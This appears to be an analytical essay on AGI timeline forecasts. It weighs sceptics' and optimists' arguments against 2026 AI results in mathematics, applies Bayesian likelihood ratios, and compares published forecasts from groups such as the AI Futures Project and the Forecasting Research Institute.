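Benson-Tilsen put the chance that the work of OpenAI and similar companies would lead to AGI by 2030 at under 4%, which he still considered high enough to justify a ban. Demski put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 60%. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen had earlier guessed a median date of around 2075, while stressing that he had almost no idea how much understanding was still missing.

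Step 4 has held up worst, because models no longer do badly on novel problems in mathematics, although they still need far more data than people. Benson-Tilsen's essay offers a possible reply, which he calls the "missing update". When a machine does something impressive, people should conclude partly that the machine is more intelligent than they thought, and partly that the task required less general intelligence. Perhaps the Riemann hypothesis, like chess, required less general intelligence than mathematicians assumed.

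That is a reasonable thing to say about any one task, but if people say it after every success, no success can count as evidence. Demski compares this to "god-of-the-gaps" arguments, in which people credit God with whatever science has not yet explained. Sceptics can avoid the problem by naming in advance what would change their minds. Benson-Tilsen did so when he said that his argument would look silly if models produced plenty of genuinely new and useful insights. The hundreds of results from October come close to meeting his condition, though he could reply that most of them are new theorems, not new concepts. It is unclear whether he has revised his estimate since the 2026 results.

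### Wyeth's challenge

Cole Wyeth, who studies mathematical models of ideal agents, set a more concrete test in early 2025. In a passage that Demski quotes, Wyeth wrote that language models had "never done anything important". He said they had not proved a theorem anyone cared about, written anything people would want to read a year later, or made a single new connection in science. When a commenter asked what would count, he replied that proving any open mathematical conjecture would, unless someone had constructed the conjecture for that purpose.

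OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture meets this standard. A commenter on Wyeth's posts had cited Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, as still believing that language models had produced no new ideas. Litt later called the disproof the first result produced autonomously by an AI "that I find exciting in itself", according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans for 80 years* (2026).

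By then Wyeth had changed his mind. In late 2025, he wrote that reasoning models had improved more than he had expected. He still saw no very convincing original insights, but said that if he had to bet, "the writing is on the wall". He also lost a wager with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project about how quickly AI would manage longer tasks. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Wyeth had suspected that much recent progress was illusory and that this would become clear before the horizon reached eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026. Wyeth then said that "very short timelines are more likely than not", but that the wager was not his main reason.

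He was more cautious about mathematics. After the dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations in September, he pointed out that mathematical results had become valuable to AI companies as marketing. Few people had worked on such problems before, and they were paid little, so extra effort alone might produce many more theorems "even without superhuman math models". This is a good reason not to treat the number of theorems as a measure of ability. Extra effort explains the October release less well, since each result cost OpenAI little once it had trained the model.

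Even a model that passes Wyeth's test might contribute little to AI research. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, a 2025 post, asks separately whether language models can "solve math" and whether they can "close the loop" on AI research by doing the work that produces their own successors. A model could solve math by settling conjectures that people had already stated, but closing the loop might require it to decide what to investigate.

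### Human data as a ceiling

Demski argued early on that models had gone from writing like young schoolchildren in 2018 to writing like graduate students in 2024, and that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at the human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that it would be no coincidence, because models learn from human writing. Demski conceded that this defeated his argument as stated, but replied that changes in training had already raised the ceiling twice.

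| Training method | What the model learns from | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | Human writing | What people can produce in quantity |
| Human feedback | People's ratings of answers | What people can recognise as good |
| Verifiable rewards | Automatic checks | What a program can test |

Most people can recognise a good joke they could not have written, so the second ceiling is higher than the first. A program can test some answers that nobody could have found, so the third can be higher still. Demski expected further changes to bring models closer to inferring everything that follows from human knowledge by deduction or induction.

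The results of 2026 support Demski on mathematics. Claude had no human proof of the Riemann hypothesis to copy, so human data does not limit a model to what people have already achieved. Demski also predicted that a model would eventually have to invent new abstractions in its written reasoning to get better at proving theorems. The reasoning behind the unit distance disproof, in which the model turned an apparent nuisance into the source of a counterexample, is at least a step in that direction.

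The objection still has some force where no program can check the answer and training has to rely on human judgement. But that reliance cannot be what held back the agents whose AI research papers the human authors rejected, because people can recognise much better work than those agents produced. The agents were not near the ceiling set by human judgement. Even when a training method has a high ceiling, we can't infer from it whether or when the method will get there.

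### One obstacle at a time

In an earlier discussion, Mateusz objected that even if Demski could suggest a remedy for each weakness of language models that Benson-Tilsen named, there would be further weaknesses that neither had thought of. Safety researchers make the same complaint about plans to fix the dangers of AI one by one. Demski replied that the two cases differ because a single unforeseen danger from a very powerful system could be fatal, whereas developers who fail to improve a model can try again.

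ARC-AGI-3 is a good recent example, since the best models went from near-total failure to high scores within eight months. Demski's own example was BabyLM, a challenge to train language models on roughly as much text as a person encounters. Entrants matched the 2019 model GPT-2. Benson-Tilsen asked what the point was, since GPT-2 was much worse than current models. Demski answered that he had once thought these networks could not learn language at all from so little text, and that the entrants had small budgets.

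Benson-Tilsen's essay gives two reasons for doubt. First, a lack of obstacles is not enough to make something work. A bridge, for example, stays up only if somebody knows how to build it. Second, a working example of an idea may be far weaker than the full idea. AlphaZero learned through self-play, but a child's play has much more structure than a game against a copy of oneself.

Developers can try again after a failure, but how long they will take to succeed depends partly on how many obstacles remain, which nobody knows. If each obstacle takes six months and developers have to remove them one after another, four obstacles take two years and forty take twenty. Developers have removed the measurable ones quickly, partly because they can use benchmarks to check whether a remedy has worked. An obstacle that nobody knows how to measure could last much longer.

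### Good enough at AI research

Demski's most important reply is that progress can speed up before AI overcomes all its weaknesses. If AI can do the laborious parts of AI research, human researchers will have more time to think, and the next change in training will come sooner. MIRI's *Erdos Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026), a briefing published after the unit distance disproof, warns that OpenAI and Anthropic already intend to use AI to improve future models "with minimal human oversight".

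Benson-Tilsen accepts that AI can speed up the relevant research but thinks it unlikely to much more than double the pace. He believes that most researchers never have the kind of ideas that are missing, and that extra time does not produce them. He also thinks the companies are working on something else: "If you work on not-the-thing 3x faster, so what?" Demski doubts that the ideas are so rare. Many algorithms become 10 or 100 times faster through a series of modest improvements, and researchers can often test an idea about AI just by trying it.

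They disagree about how much of the research AI can do. If AI does a share *p* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research goes 1/(1 - *p*) times as fast. That is twice as fast if AI does half the work, five times if it does 80%, and 20 times if it does 95%. A limit of about twice the old pace therefore implies that roughly half the work needs something AI cannot supply.

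The experiments on AI research give both of them some support. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI agents completed all the engineering but showed poor judgement, and models also fell well short on the Epoch invention test. This suggests judgement is still a bottleneck, but the results do not show how much of the work depends on it. That share may shrink if cheap AI labour lets a laboratory run a hundred experiments where a researcher with good judgement would have run five.

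### How much one result should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the size of an update. In its odds form,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose the hypothesis is that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive before 2030, and the evidence is that AI solved famous open problems in 2026. The numbers below are illustrative.

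The same evidence can justify a large or small change in a forecast, depending on how likely that evidence was if timelines are long. For example, a forecaster might start with odds of 1:3 for short timelines, which is a 25% chance. They think the evidence had a 60% chance of appearing if timelines are short and a 15% chance if they are long. The ratio is 4, so the new odds are 4:3, or 57%. If the second figure is 40% instead of 15%, the ratio is 1.5 and the new odds are 1.5:3, or 33%.

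A high ratio makes sense for someone who expected long timelines because they believed language models could not be creative, since the proofs would have been very unlikely if that were true. The case for a high ratio is stronger because sceptics had named the test in advance and most of the October results needed only a single prompt.

There are several reasons for a lower ratio. MAA's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdős problem* attributes the unit distance disproof to a willingness to assume that Erdős was wrong and keep applying known approaches, though it adds that a graduate student who had done this would now be a celebrity. Such patience may be less useful in AI research, where a mistake can waste a long training run. Erdős's problems may also suit AI unusually well, a possibility mathematicians are now investigating, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are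 Falling to AI* (2026). The Riemann proof weakens this last reason, but it too came from a field where a computer can check every step.

A forecaster also has to count evidence for long timelines. Suppose the weak results in open-ended research are half as likely if timelines are short as if they are long, a ratio of 0.5. Combined with a ratio of 4 for mathematics, this raises the odds of short timelines from 1:3 (25%) to 2:3 (40%). If the ratio for mathematics is only 1.5, the odds fall to 0.75:3 (20%).

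The unit distance disproof, the October release and the Riemann proof probably have a common cause in better models and better training for mathematics. Once someone has taken the first success into account, the others are less surprising and should count for less. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply the odds by 4 separately for each, which would raise a probability of 25% to 96%.

Agreeing on the ratio would not settle the dispute between Benson-Tilsen and Demski either, because most of the gap between their forecasts comes from what they believed beforehand. For example, a ratio of 4 would raise a 4% forecast to 14% and a 60% forecast to 86%.

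### Current forecasts

Published forecasts differ by more than twenty years, partly because they are about different events. The shortest come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that all its forecasters expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the forecaster with the shortest timeline had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They base the change mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *"I was seriously wrong"* (November 2026).

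Two founders of DeepMind also expect AGI soon. The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (October 2026) reports that Hassabis expects a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years. Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports Legg's forecast for a lower standard, roughly an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do.

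*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts of a much more demanding event. The Forecasting Research Institute asked outside experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is not mainly physical.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
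| AI Futures Project | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens this century |
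| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, if it happens this century |

The last two rows are conditional on the event happening this century. If an expert gives that an 80% chance, a conditional median of 2050 means only a 40% chance by 2050. The word "every" also makes the date later, because a single occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay it. The institute polled the panel in April and May, before nearly all the year's major results in mathematics.

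These differences do not fully explain the gap. The AI Futures Project gives about even odds that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a standard at least as demanding as beating 90th-percentile professionals in most occupations. The forecasters disagree about AI as well as definitions. They also have different incentives. Hassabis runs a company that benefits from excitement about AI, and people who choose to work full-time on forecasts of powerful AI are more likely than others to expect it soon.

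Opinion has also fluctuated more than the technology. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* reports that many experts became sceptical of short timelines during 2025, then suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion in early 2026. AI gradually became more useful throughout this period.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) describes a more moderate change of mind. Its author roughly doubled their estimate of the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. That change in odds implies a likelihood ratio of a little over 2.

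### The date for the Riemann hypothesis

Forecasters' record on mathematics is a reason to distrust the later dates. Mowshowitz reports that just before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, the forecast date for one was about 2035 on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. As recently as July, the date had been in the 2040s. He notes that many participants do not keep their forecasts up to date, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than 2035, but still well after 2026.

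One surprise does not prove that a forecast was bad, because unlikely things sometimes happen. But the forecast had been moving towards earlier dates for months, and the theorem excluding zeros above 7/8 had been public for six weeks, which suggests that forecasters were reacting too slowly to evidence they already had. Claude did no better when asked about a 40-day window. It put the chance of a proof at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

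People then updated too far. Within a week, a betting market on whether somebody would settle the P versus NP problem before 2028 went from 5% to over 50%. The problem is, roughly, whether every puzzle with a quickly checkable answer can also be solved quickly. A move from 5% to 50% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19, which is a lot to infer from one proof in a different field. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, though he also thinks the original 5% was too low.

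Forecasts of AI's practical skills have been wrong in both directions. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 15 hours as the cautious estimate. Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours early that year, although such estimates are unreliable for long tasks. By contrast, *AI 2027* predicted that coding agents would score 85% on a test of fixing real software bugs by the middle of 2025, but Wyeth noted that the best score was still about 81% that December.

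The Riemann error is therefore a good reason to widen a forecast and put more probability on early dates, but it doesn't justify making every forecast nine years earlier. Forecasters misjudged how fast AI would improve at problems with checkable answers, and they may or may not have made the same mistake about its progress at running a company or choosing a research question.

### Anything testable, or a remaining gap

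Yudkowsky thinks the mistake does carry over. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should extend to "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. He compares the proof to a private company's announcement that it has produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. That uranium would not yet be good enough for weapons, but the same process might soon produce weapons-grade uranium.

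The opposing view is that research consists largely of work nobody can test conclusively, and that the rejected papers and the Epoch invention test show how much models still need to improve. A laboratory can test whether a new training method improves a score, but it is much harder to test whether a line of research is worth six months, or whether a method that helps a small model will also help a large one.

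Yudkowsky's view fits software best. An author at Redwood Research expected that by the end of 2026, models would have at least a 50% chance of completing some programming tasks that would take a person years, as long as the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. For 90% reliability, the author expected a limit of only hours or days. Much AI research is programming of this kind, so models could speed it up considerably even if they had no talent for choosing research questions.

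However, some results can be tested more reliably than others, which may be why models did badly on the invention test even though it had a score. Lean can definitively check whether each attempted proof is valid, while the score from a single training run is noisy. More computing power would help, because a laboratory could repeat each experiment and average the scores, but halving the noise takes four times as many runs.

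The gap may also close faster than the tests suggest. Famous conjectures did not require a kind of insight that models lacked, although many people thought they did. AI research may also need less of that insight than researchers think. If so, Benson-Tilsen's missing update would support short timelines, because a task that needs less general intelligence is easier to automate.

For a forecast about AI research, a combined ratio of about 2 seems more reasonable than 4. The proofs removed one of the best arguments for long timelines, but AI systems still did poorly on the most direct tests of research ability. A ratio of 2 would raise a 25% forecast to 40%. The ratio should rise if a model invents a training method as good as SDPO without having seen it, or writes a paper that the original researchers would accept. It should fall if the strongest models keep failing at such tasks with generous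 budgets, even if they solve the remaining Millennium Prize Problems.
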